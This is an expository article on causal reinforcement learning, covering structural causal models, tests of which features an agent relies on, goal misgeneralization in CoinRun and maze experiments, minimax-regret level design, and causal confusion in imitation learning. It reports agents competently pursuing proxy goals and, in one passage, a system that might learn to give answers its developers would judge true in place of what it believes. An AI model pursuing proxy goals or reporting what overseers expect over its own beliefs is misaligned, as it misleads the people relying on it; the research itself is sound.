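# Causal reinforcement learning and tests of which features an agent relies on

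## Reinforcement learning, causal models and what it means to rely on a feature

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Because the reward depends on what the agent does and not on what it was responding to, an agent can score well by using a feature of the situation that merely accompanied success during training. For example, a program that always finds the prize in a maze may be steering by the prize itself or by a floor colour that happened to indicate which side the prize was on.

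Causal reinforcement learning applies the mathematics of cause and effect to reinforcement learning. During training, researchers use causal models to separate the features that matter from those that only correlate with them. After training, they use the models again when they change one thing in the environment and check whether the agent's behaviour changes. A feature here is any describable aspect of the situation, such as a coin's position or the colour of the floor.

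### The Markov decision process

The standard model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), writes it as (S, A, P, R, γ). S is the set of states the world can be in, and A is the set of actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a) is the immediate reward. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend on the past only through the present state and action.

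At each step the agent finds itself in a state, acts, collects a reward and moves to a new state. The sum of its discounted rewards is the return:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away adds about a third as much to the return as the same reward now. The agent's policy, written π(a | s), is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes, and the aim of learning is to find a policy with the highest expected return. In many tasks the agent sees only part of the state, such as a camera image, and has to choose its actions from that.

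This definition does not include features. Two policies that choose the same actions in every state visited during training receive the same return, even if they respond to different features.

### Structural causal models

A Markov decision process gives the probability of the next state after an action, but it does not divide the state into parts or specify which parts affect which. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) represents these relationships with the structural causal model of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The model contains the variables of interest and background variables, which stand for everything left out. It also has an equation for each variable of interest, which gives its value from its direct causes and noise, and a probability distribution over the background variables.

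Here is a small one. An operator runs a machine and on each run picks action 1 or action 0. Before choosing, the operator sees a condition U, say whether the raw material is good (U = 1) or poor (U = 0), each with probability 1/2. With good material the operator picks action 1 nine times in ten; with poor material, one time in ten. Action 1 then succeeds with probability 0.7 on good material and 0.2 on poor. Action 0 succeeds with probability 0.8 on good material and 0.3 on poor. If N and M are independent noise terms, each uniform between 0 and 1, the following equations reproduce all of these numbers:

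- U = 1 with probability 1/2, otherwise 0
- A = 1 if N < 0.1 + 0.8U, otherwise 0
- Y = 1 (success) if M < 0.3 + 0.5U − 0.1A, otherwise 0

The model's graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The arrows are U → A, U → Y and A → Y. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than including one, because a missing arrow rules out a direct effect, while an arrow only allows for one.

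U is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate even when neither causes the other. Here the action does have its own effect, since action 1 lowers the chance of success by 0.1 on either kind of material.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Someone with a log of the operator's runs can ask three different kinds of question, and the answers need different amounts of knowledge.

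Association concerns what goes with what. Among the runs in which the operator took action 1, how many succeeded? In 1,000 runs, the expected counts are these:

| | Action 1 | Action 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Good material (U = 1) | 315 of 450 (0.70) | 40 of 50 (0.80) |
| Poor material (U = 0) | 10 of 50 (0.20) | 135 of 450 (0.30) |
| All runs in the log | 325 of 500 (0.65) | 175 of 500 (0.35) |
| If someone set the action | 0.45 | 0.55 |

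In the log, action 1 averages 0.65 and action 0 averages 0.35, although action 0 is better in both rows above. This is because 90% of the runs with action 1 used good material and 90% of the runs with action 0 used poor material, so comparing the averages mostly measures the difference in material.

Intervention concerns what would happen if someone set the action from outside. The notation is do(A = 1), and the operation on the model is simple: delete the equation for A, write A = 1 in its place, and leave every other equation alone. This cuts the arrow from U to A. Material is now good half the time whatever the action, and action 1 succeeds with probability ½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.45, against ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.55 for action 0. The general rule is the adjustment formula:

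P(Y | do(A = a)) = Σᵤ P(Y | A = a, U = u) P(U = u)

The associational figure and the adjustment formula have the same first factor but weight it differently, which reverses the conclusion. The associational figure uses P(U = u | A = a), the distribution of conditions when the operator chose a. The adjustment formula uses P(U = u), the overall distribution of conditions.

Everything on the right-hand side comes from the log, so no experiment is needed, but two requirements must hold. First, U has to account for all the common causes of action and outcome. If the log never recorded U, the problem is harder and belongs with learning from recorded behaviour. Second, both actions have to occur under every condition. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example that violates the second requirement. Physicians prescribe treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to all the others,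 and only younger patients recover. With one setting of the example's free parameter, the log shows a recovery rate of 0 for treatment 0 and 0.375 for treatment 1, while the true effects are 0.4 and 0.3. Adjusting for age cannot correct this, because no age group received both treatments.

A counterfactual describes how a particular case would have gone if something had been different. Suppose the material was good, the operator chose action 1, and the run failed. In the model above, failure means that the noise M was at least 0.7. Action 0 succeeds on good material if M is below 0.8, which covers a third of the remaining range, so the probability that action 0 would have succeeded is 1/3. If nature instead draws separate noise for each action, the failure carries no information about how action 0 would have gone, and the probability is 0.8. The two models agree on every log and every experiment,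 so choosing between these answers requires knowing the equations themselves. This is easier in a simulator, where the noise comes from a random seed and an analyst can rerun the same episode with the same seed and one thing changed.

### What makes a learning problem causal

The operator example has a single decision, but confounding also occurs in sequences of decisions, even when the Markov property holds. Bareinboim and colleagues construct an inventory problem in which an unrecorded disturbance flips both the manager's daily order and the day's profit. The two flips cancel in the log, where expected profit is 0.1 a day regardless of the stock level or what the manager did, so no action looks better than any other. An agent that sets the order itself, by a fixed rule based on the stock level, earns 0.82 a day. With γ = 0.9, its return is 8.2, compared with the manager's 1. They also prove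 that for any model with this kind of graph, there is another that produces the same observed transitions and rewards but responds differently to interventions, so more data of the same kind would not distinguish the two.

For this reason their definition of a causal reinforcement learning task makes the source of the data part of the problem. A task has four components:

- a learning regime, which is either watching someone else act ("see") or acting oneself ("do");
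- structural assumptions, such as a causal graph or the claim that no hidden confounder exists;
- a policy space, which fixes what the agent controls and what it can observe when it chooses;
- a reward function.

Ordinary trial-and-error learning is the task with the regime "do" and no structural assumptions. One kind of learning from logs has the regime "see" and the assumption that nothing hidden influenced the actions. Learning from the operator's log, which records U, has the regime "see" and a known graph.

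The policy space matters because an agent cannot rely on what it cannot observe or remember. In one of their examples, reward depends on whether the second of two actions differs from the patient's starting condition. A policy that remembers the starting condition earns 1, while the best policy that sees only the current condition earns 0.5.

*Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) defines the field more loosely, to include any approach that brings assumptions or knowledge about causes into decision-making. That is a fair description of a varied literature. The advantage of the four-part definition is that authors have to state where the causal knowledge came from, which they can skip under the looser one.

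An agent that learns by acting is better placed to learn the effects of its actions than one that learns from logged data. Its own policy sets the action, so an unobserved condition cannot influence both the action and the outcome. But this protection covers only actions, and Deng and colleagues note that in most reinforcement learning research the agent can intervene on nothing else. It cannot, for example, change the floor's colour to test whether the colour affects the reward.

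### What affects the reward and what affects the agent

"Does the floor matter?" can mean either whether a different floor would change the reward that a given course of action brings, or whether it would change what the agent does. The first question is about the environment and the second is about the agent. Discussions of spurious correlation often conflate them, although they can have opposite answers.

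*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020), from the AI company DeepMind, describes an experiment that tests which of two correlated features an agent relies on. The experiment used a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at the end of one arm and a floor of either grass or sand. Agent A was trained only on mazes in which the floor type always matched the pill's side, and agent B on all four combinations of floor and side. When the floor and pill matched as in A's training, both agents nearly always went to the pill; with the pill on the left, each went left with probability 0.996. The experimenters then set the pill's position independently of the floor. With the pill on the left, agent B still went left with probability 0.996, but agent A's probability fell to 0.536, close to chance. Setting the floor type, by contrast, determined agent A's turn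 almost completely.

Both agents act in the same environment, where the pill's position affects reward and the floor does not. Only their policies differ, and even repeatedly watching the agents succeed would not have revealed the difference.

To define the second question exactly, we can treat the policy as one more equation in the causal model, the one that produces the action. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) does this, and says that a policy responds to a variable X if, for some intervention do(X = x) and some setting ε of all the noise in the model, the decision Dₓ(ε) differs from the decision D(ε) that the agent would otherwise have made. This is causal reliance, which means that changing the feature alone changes what the agent does. The operator relies on U in this sense because, with the noise N held at 0.5, the operator picks action 1 when the material is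 good and action 0 when it is poor.

"Alone" means that all the other equations stay the same, though variables that depend on X may change with it. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In their model, race influences which school a student attends, and the school influences the grade. A predictor that uses the school therefore responds to race, even though race is not an input. Gender is an input, but it has no bearing on grades in the model, so an accurate predictor need not respond to it. A list of an agent's inputs can therefore omit features it relies on and include features it doesn't.

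The definition is also all-or-nothing. It is met if the decision changes in even one setting of the noise, so a policy that reacts to the floor once in a million episodes counts as relying on it. Experiments instead measure the degree of reliance, as the average size of the change in behaviour over many rollouts (recorded runs of an agent in an environment).

A test of reliance shows only whether an agent uses a feature. Judging whether that reliance is a fault also requires knowing whether the feature changes which action is best in the environment. A feature can affect reward without doing so. In the operator example, U has the largest effect on success, adding 0.5 to its probability, but action 0 is better whether U is 1 or 0, so a good policy doesn't need U. The operator, who responds to U, succeeds 50% of the time, while someone who always took action 0 would succeed 55% of the time.

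Everitt and colleagues, following earlier work, call an observation material if the best attainable expected reward falls when the agent loses access to it. In the mazes where agent A trained, neither the sight of the floor nor the sight of the pill is material on its own, because each carries all the information in the other. An agent that can see only one of them can still collect every pill. Agent A's policy was close to optimal for these mazes, and the reward gave it no incentive to learn agent B's policy instead.

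### Three meanings of "the right feature"

The claim that agent A learned the wrong feature has at least three meanings, depending on what counts as the right feature. The right feature may be a cause of reward, meaning that an intervention on it changes the reward. It may be a stable predictor, whose relation to reward holds across all the situations of interest. Or it may be the feature the designer intended the agent to use.

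In the maze, the pill's position causes reward, predicts reward and is what the designer intends the agent to use, so the verdict there is easy. But these three properties can belong to different features. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point out that the phase of the moon governs both the tides and the brightness of the night, so brightness is a useful predictor of the tide even though it doesn't affect it. Suppose an agent decides each night whether to send a barge across a sandbar, and a sensor on the far side gives a reward for every barge that passes. The depth of the water is a cause of reward, and the brightness of the night predicts the depth month after month without causing reward. The harbour master wants cargo delivered and intends the agent to check that the barge is loaded. But the sensor also gives a reward for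 empty barges, so the load has no effect on reward and may not even correlate with it.

An agent that relies on moonlight fails the causal standard but passes the stability standard, at least until clouds or floodlights arrive. An agent that relies on depth and ignores the cargo passes both standards but still does not do what the harbour master wanted, because the reward is wrong. Better causal knowledge of what produces that reward would only help the agent earn it more efficiently, still without delivering the cargo.

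Causal reinforcement learning tends to treat cause and stability as one. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues express stability as a condition on a reduced description φ(S) of the state: the probability of reward given φ(S) and the action should be the same in every environment e and e′,

Pₑ(R | φ(S), A) = Pₑ′(R | φ(S), A)

They argue that a policy built only on causal predictors is robust to changes of environment. They give the example of a car that learns in sunny California to accelerate under a blue sky and then fails in overcast Seattle, where the geometry of the road is still a reliable guide. The argument is sound as long as the causal mechanism stays the same. A barge with a deeper keel would change the relation between depth and reward, and an agent that relied on depth would run it aground. Conversely, moonlight satisfies the equation in any set of harbours with clear skies and no floodlights,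 even though it causes nothing that the sensor registers.

Bell and Wang coded 287 machine-learning papers to see what researchers mean when they call a correlation spurious. Only 12 papers (4%) relied on a causal definition. The most common standard was whether the correlation generalizes to new data (126 papers), followed by whether it is relevant to the task (104), whether it is harmful (80) and whether a human would use it (53). Some papers were counted under more than one standard. Bell and Wang conclude that what counts as spurious depends on who is judging.

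That claim goes a little too far. Once someone has fixed the reward and the range of situations, whether a feature causes the reward and whether it keeps predicting the reward across that range are matters of fact. But someone has to choose the range, and Bell and Wang are right that papers rarely state it. No correlation holds under every conceivable change, so requiring stability without stating a range would make every feature spurious.

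The most workable definition therefore combines stability with the designer's purposes. A feature is spurious if it correlates with reward or with correct actions in training, but its link to them breaks in other situations the agent should handle. Deng and colleagues give an example from the history of scurvy. Citrus juice prevented the disease, and people credited its acidity. This belief did no harm while the juice was fresh, because the acid and the vitamin C came together. Then suppliers began to heat the juice to purify it, which destroyed the vitamin, so the juice no longer worked. People concluded that acidity had only been a placebo and blamed rotten meat instead, an error that badly harmed Scott's Antarctic expedition. They were right to reject acidity, but they had no causal model from which to work out what it had been a proxy for.

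## Training environments in which a proxy goal works as well as the real one

When two features always occur together in training, a reinforcement learning algorithm has no data that distinguishes a reward for one from a reward for the other. The algorithm adjusts the policy using the situations the agent met, the actions it took and the rewards it received. Suppose the reward function R rewards the agent for touching a coin, and the coin always lies against the right-hand wall. Another function, R′, that rewarded the agent for reaching the wall would give the same rewards at the same moments. Replacing R with R′ would not change the data the algorithm receives, so with the same random seed it would produce the same policy. Neither more levels of the same kind nor a better optimizer would change this.

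Reaching the wall is a proxy goal, meaning that it calls for nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but different behaviour elsewhere. Goal misgeneralization is the competent pursuit of a proxy goal in new situations, so an agent that merely breaks down does not qualify. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that failed in both ways. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following a partner that knew the order. When the experimenters turned its view upside down, it got stuck in one spot. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it followed that partner around the obstacles, collecting penalties, and did far worse than an agent acting at random. Only the second failure is goal misgeneralization, because the agent was still competently following its partner. The reward was correct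 throughout, unlike in the harbour master example, where the sensor rewarded empty barges.

### The CoinRun experiment

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform video game, to test how well agents generalize across levels. The agent's character starts at the far left of each level, and a single coin, the only source of reward, lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between. A level ends when the character dies or collects the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. Running to the right-hand end therefore works as well as going for the coin in every level.

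jbkjr and Langosco (2021), in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, first reported what happens when the two come apart, and Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, published the full study. They trained neural networks that saw only the game's pixels, on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps, with the coin always next to the right-hand wall. Then they tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. This is an intervention on the coin's position. The agents still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but they mostly ran past the coin and on to the end.

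The experimenters counted two kinds of failure, since either could explain a low score on the test levels. They recorded a capability failure when the agent died or got stuck without reaching either the coin or the end, and measured this on levels like those used in training. They recorded goal misgeneralization when the agent missed the coin but reached the end, which they measured on levels with randomly placed coins.

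An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident. Langosco and colleagues therefore calculated how often a policy would miss the coin if it treated the coin as invisible. Even the agents that had always trained with the coin at the end missed it somewhat less often than this baseline, so the paper's claim that the agent generally ignores the coin "completely" is slightly too strong.

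They also trained agents with different shares of randomly placed coins in the training levels. A reader commenting on jbkjr and Langosco's post pointed out that a share of just 2% reduced goal misgeneralization to about a third of its former rate. Larger shares reduced it further. The reader also noticed that capability failures became more frequent, and guessed that these agents had learned that running right was not enough but had not become good enough at anything more complicated.

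An agent would have done well in training by either running right or heading for a tall wall. To separate the two, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. The network also had a second output, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and guides training but does not choose the actions. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, and adding or removing a coin made no discernible difference to it. The network had therefore learned one substitute for the coin in choosing actions (moving right) and another in estimating reward (the wall).

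This contrasts with an earlier analysis of a network trained on ordinary CoinRun levels, in which visualization tools seemed to show that the network attached value to the coin. jbkjr and Langosco applied the same tools to levels with moved coins, and most of that value disappeared. But the researcher Jacob Hilton commented that their test levels came from a slightly different version of the game than the network had trained on, so the coin's position was not the only change.

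Shah and colleagues replicated the main experiment in 2022 with a different learning algorithm and a network with memory. They averaged over ten training runs and tested each agent on 1,000 episodes. When they made the coin invisible, the agents that had trained with a fixed coin earned almost the same reward as before, so those agents must have been collecting coins mainly by accident. The replication's *coinrun videos* show them going to the end of the level and staying alive there until time runs out, earning no reward.

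Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect it everywhere, including in the 80% where they had never seen one. The training levels only had to include enough cases in which the coin and the end of the level were in different places. The number needed depends on the task. When Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese in a maze, and let the cheese appear in a gradually larger region around one corner, the mouse kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

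### Which of the two goals the agent learns

When the reward fits two goals equally well, which one the agent learns depends on chance and on the inductive biases of the network and the training algorithm, meaning their built-in tendency to learn some patterns more readily than others. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour proxies that use simpler features, or that the agent can achieve more often than the real goal. In their example, an agent in a maze earns reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. The agents trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then faced mazes with twice as many keys as chests. There they went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

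More specific predictions are hard to make. In another of their mazes, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* studied more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and traced the preference to the particular colour channel of the image that the agent had learned to use to detect its goal. The choice of channel was arbitrary, and repeating the training with a different random seed could change the preference.

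In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes, then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. Shape tended to matter more than colour. The agents' choices were also fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and for about 90% of held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Agents trained on one goal and then another continued to value features of the first goal, even features that the second goal lacked. An agent's final goal therefore can't always be inferred from its latest reward, because it can also depend on earlier training.

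### Changing the goal after training

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to correct the goal of a *CoinRun* agent, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), after training. ACE first trained on ordinary levels with the coin at the right. It then explored 50 levels with moved coins, without receiving any reward, and saved images from the first 50 time steps. It used this data to construct two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and the other for getting the coin.

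One version of ACE, which Armstrong and colleagues call "prudent", maximized the average of the two. The other version relied on a person to look at an image typical of each candidate and pick the right one. It then trained for another 100,000 time steps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen function as its reward. Armstrong and colleagues tested the agents on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins:

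| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Baseline that moves or jumps right at random | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE | 65.42% |
| ACE after a person's choice | 71.70% |

Without a baseline, the standard agent's 59% might look like partial success. The agent beat the baseline by 3.63 percentage points, and Armstrong and colleagues think this lead may come only from avoiding monsters and lava. The replication by Shah and colleagues avoids this difficulty by testing the same agent with the coin visible and with it invisible, so the agent's skill is the same in both conditions.

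Armstrong and colleagues overstate their result when they present the CoinRun problem as solved. The best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels, and they do not report how well an agent trained on moved coins with the true reward would do. The algorithm is also proprietary. ACE saw levels with moved coins before the test, unlike the standard agent and the agents in the two earlier studies that had trained only with a fixed coin.

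Still, the design is right to seek information outside the training rewards, which could not determine which candidate goal was correct. Here, a person supplied it by choosing between two images. Without that choice, the prudent agent gained about six points over the standard agent, because a player can often pick up the coin on the way to the end. If pursuing one candidate goal ruled out the other, averaging them would help much less.

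### When the two goals come apart only rarely

Proxy goals can also persist when training contains evidence against them. In an experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent earned reward for collecting apples and lost reward when monsters caught it. Shields protected it but earned nothing. It trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, it often created a new situation by destroying all the monsters, then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Training had rewarded apples and not shields, but preferring shields had barely reduced the agent's reward there. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which gave them some experience without monsters, did not have this problem.

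Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out how rare such evidence can be before it stops ruling out the proxy. They call one complete setting of the environment a level, written θ. In their main example, a level is a maze with its walls, a mouse and a piece of cheese. The true goal R is to reach the cheese, and the proxy goal R̃ is to reach the top-left corner. V(π; θ) is the expected return of policy π on level θ under the true goal. They define two kinds of level:

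- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. Mazes with the cheese in the corner are of this kind.
- A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible return under the true goal. Most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are of this kind, because the mouse can go to the corner and stay there.

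Training on a non-distinguishing level can never discourage optimal pursuit of the proxy. Training on a distinguishing level can, although some policies that are optimal for the proxy may also do well there. For example, a mouse heading for the corner still gets the reward if it passes the cheese on the way.

Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β the larger share in deployment, and let returns lie between 0 and 1. Training is never perfect, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues accept any policy whose result is within a tolerance ε of the best possible. They compare two objectives.

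The usual objective is to maximize the expected return over the training levels. For this objective, they prove that if α ≤ ε, at least one acceptable policy pursues the proxy optimally in deployment and falls more than βC short of the best return under the true goal. The proof constructs a policy that follows the proxy on every level. This policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels. On distinguishing levels, it follows the proxy in a way that does badly under the true goal, but it loses at most 1 on each. Its average loss in training is therefore at most α, which is within the tolerance ε.

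Suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing and the tolerance is 2%, so α = 0.01 and ε = 0.02. Suppose also that the best policy earns 1 on every level, while a mouse that always runs to the corner earns 1 if the cheese is there and 0 if it is not. In training this mouse earns

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99,

which is only 0.01 below the best possible and so acceptable. If 90% of levels in deployment are distinguishing, it earns 0.10.

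The alternative objective uses regret, which is the gap between the best possible return on a level and the return the policy gets there:

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Minimax expected regret means choosing the policy with the smallest expected regret when an adversary picks the distribution of levels to maximize that regret. The adversary would pick only mazes with the cheese outside the corner if the mouse always runs to the corner. The mouse's regret in those mazes is 1 − 0 = 1, far above the tolerance of 0.02.

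For this objective, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best return in deployment, whatever levels occur there. They assume that the policy can observe which level it is in, so a single policy can be optimal on every level and the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has regret of at most ε on every distribution of levels. In the example, such a policy would earn at least 0.98.

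The tolerance is 0.02 in both cases. If it applies to the average loss over training levels, an agent can fail completely on 2% of them and still meet it, but if it applies to the worst-case loss, the agent cannot fail completely on any level.

The condition α ≤ ε does not sharply separate dangerous cases from safe ones. If the share of distinguishing levels in the example rises to 3%, a mouse that always ran to the corner would lose 0.03 and no longer be acceptable. But a mouse that ran to the corner on two-thirds of those levels and to the cheese on the rest would lose 0.03 × ⅔ = 0.02, still within the tolerance. The theorem also does not imply that training will find a bad policy when α is small, only that the objective does not exclude one. Inductive biases may still favour the intended goal.

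The minimax regret guarantee is weaker when the agent cannot tell levels apart. For example, two levels might look identical, but going left earns 1 in the first and going right earns 1 in the second. If the adversary chooses each level half the time, every policy has an expected regret of 0.5. A policy could also have a regret of 0.5 on the cheese levels and still be minimax-optimal, because reducing that regret would not improve its worst case. For such environments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues add a term to the bound that measures how much extra regret this allows.

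### Regret-based training in practice

Ordinary training on varied levels goes by the name of domain randomization. A program draws levels from a fixed distribution and trains the policy on them, so a rare kind of level stays rare however badly the policy does on it. Regret-based environment design changes the mix of levels as training goes on. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two versions. The simpler one, prioritized level replay, maintains a store of 4,096 levels and alternates between two kinds of cycle:

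1. In a search cycle, it draws new levels from the original distribution, runs the current policy on them and estimates its regret. It keeps the levels with the highest regret and does not train the policy on these runs.
2. In a replay cycle, it draws levels from the store, trains the policy on them and updates their regret estimates.

While the mouse runs to the corner, mazes with the cheese elsewhere have high regret and stay in the store, so their share of training rises well above α. As the mouse learns to reach the cheese, the regret on these mazes falls and other mazes can replace them.

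The more advanced version, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the levels it has just used for training, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting position. It keeps the edited levels that produce high regret, so one useful level can yield many similar ones.

Both versions require a value for the best possible return on each level. One estimator uses the highest return the agent has achieved on that level. The other calculates the true maximum with a program written for that environment, which is possible for small mazes but rarely for other environments.

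Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried selecting the levels with the lowest return, which does not require knowing the maximum return. In the corner maze, the store filled with levels in which walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. These made up about 80% of the store for most training distributions, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels with cheese in the corner. No policy can earn any return on such a level, so the agents learned little and performed badly even on ordinary levels. Selecting by regret avoids this problem because the regret on an impossible level is zero.

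The main experiments used three gridworlds, each 13 squares by 13, and shares of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. Domain randomization needed a substantial share before the agents generalized correctly:

| Environment | True goal | Proxy goal | Share needed by domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | about 10% |
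| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | about 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | about 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well on non-distinguishing levels, and on distinguishing levels they scored highly on the proxy. Their low return therefore came from goal misgeneralization rather than a loss of skill.

In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods generalized correctly when 1% of levels distinguished the real goal from the proxy, and some needed fewer. Domain randomization needed 10%. ACCEL with the exact maximum was robust in all three environments at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000.

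These methods took nearly twice as long to run as domain randomization in the two cheese environments, about 80 minutes per training run compared with 40. Domain randomization did not fully catch up when it was trained for longer. In Cheese on a Dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained it for 1.5 billion steps instead of 200 million. When 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, it gradually stopped misgeneralizing, as one would expect if longer training reduces the optimization error. With smaller shares, it still did worse than most regret-based methods did after 200 million steps.

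All the regret-based methods except ACCEL with the exact maximum also misgeneralized when the share of distinguishing levels fell below some threshold above zero. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the estimated maximum did worse than plain domain randomization. Chests are scarce in that environment's distinguishing levels, so an agent rarely achieves a high return by luck. The highest return so far is therefore a poor estimate of the highest possible return, which makes the regret estimate misleading. In tests on 122 versions of the same maze that differed only in the position of the cheese, some policies failed at certain positions despite doing well at others.

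The thresholds depend on the experimental design. In Cheese on a Dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately encouraged the proxy by showing the agent the dish in six input channels and the cheese in only one. When each had a single channel, all the methods were fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were rare. The 1% in the table therefore applies to a task designed to favor the proxy. CoinRun, where placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels made a large difference, is a different task. Neither figure indicates what share of distinguishing levels another environment would need.

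### What regret-based training takes for granted

The minimax regret theorem concerns the worst of all possible levels, but a training program can use only the levels it can generate. Prioritized level replay can store only levels it has drawn, so it failed when the training distribution contained no distinguishing levels. ACCEL had the same problem in the main experiments because the experimenters had barred edits that would turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. When they allowed edits that could move the cheese anywhere, ACCEL generalized correctly even when none of the starting levels were distinguishing.

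The designers did not have to know which proxy the agent would learn, which is an advantage, but they did have to build an environment in which the cheese could move independently of the corner. In causal terms, someone has to make the intervention on the cheese available, because the agent cannot perform it. This is easy in a gridworld and much harder when nobody has thought of the feature as something that could change. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant that was trained before the COVID-19 pandemic and learned to book restaurants for a user's meetings, regardless of the user's preferences. Its designers would have needed to include a pandemic, or something else that made restaurants a bad choice, in the training situations.

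Training must also provide the correct reward on distinguishing levels, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in these unusual cases. Regret-based training could then make things worse, because an agent that did what its designers wanted would appear to have high regret wherever the reward was wrong. The algorithm would select more of those levels and train the agent to stop behaving as desired.

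Sometimes nobody can provide the correct reward. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about the weather using reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers see the same reports but have no measurement of sunshine, so they cannot make the reward depend directly on whether the sun was shining. They want the system to report what it believes, but it could instead learn to give the answers they would judge true.

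Friedl and colleagues prove that training may produce a system of this second kind even if every judgement during training is correct. Their result covers any training method that does not favour some agents over others when all of them are optimal under every change to the environment. Minimizing worst-case regret would not help, because a system that predicts the developers' judgements can have zero regret on every level if those judgements determine the reward.

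## Learning from recorded behaviour: mistaking effects for causes

Imitation learning trains an agent to copy an expert's recorded behaviour. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, a network receives what the expert observed at each moment and learns to predict the action the expert took. This requires no reward function, so it avoids the problem of a reward that fits two goals. But a similar problem arises because a recording contains the expert's actions without the reasons for them, so anything that regularly accompanied an action can help the network predict it.

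*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two identical networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. Network A's input images show the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, while network B's show the same scenes with the dashboard covered. Both learn to predict the recorded driver's actions accurately, but only network B drives well. Network A has learned to brake when the light is on, and because the light comes on only after someone has braked, it does not brake for a pedestrian.

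This failure is causal confusion, in which a learner treats a correlate or an effect of the right action as its cause.

### Why more information can make a clone worse

In the causal graph that de Haan and colleagues use, Xᵗ stands for the variables the expert observes at time t, and Aᵗ for the expert's action. Some of the variables, such as the pedestrian's position, have an arrow to Aᵗ. The others, such as the brake light, are nuisance variables and have none. But every variable in Xᵗ also depends on the previous state and action, Zᵗ = (Xᵗ⁻¹, Aᵗ⁻¹), which is therefore a confounder:

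brake light ← Zᵗ → pedestrian's position → Aᵗ

If the driver was braking for a pedestrian a moment ago, the brake light is on now. The pedestrian is probably still in the road, so the driver brakes again. The light and the next action correlate, although neither causes the other.

Testing the network on unseen recordings from the same expert does not reveal the problem, because the correlation holds there too. The correlation breaks when the clone drives, since Zᵗ now contains the clone's own last action. If the clone has not braked, the dashboard light is off whether or not there is a pedestrian. Covering the dashboard removes information but also the shortcut, so the network has to use its view of the road.

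To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the input in five standard tasks: MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the games, the previous action appeared as a small symbol on the screen. For comparison, they trained the same networks on the same demonstrations without the previous action, replacing it with random noise in MountainCar and Hopper and leaving the game images unchanged.

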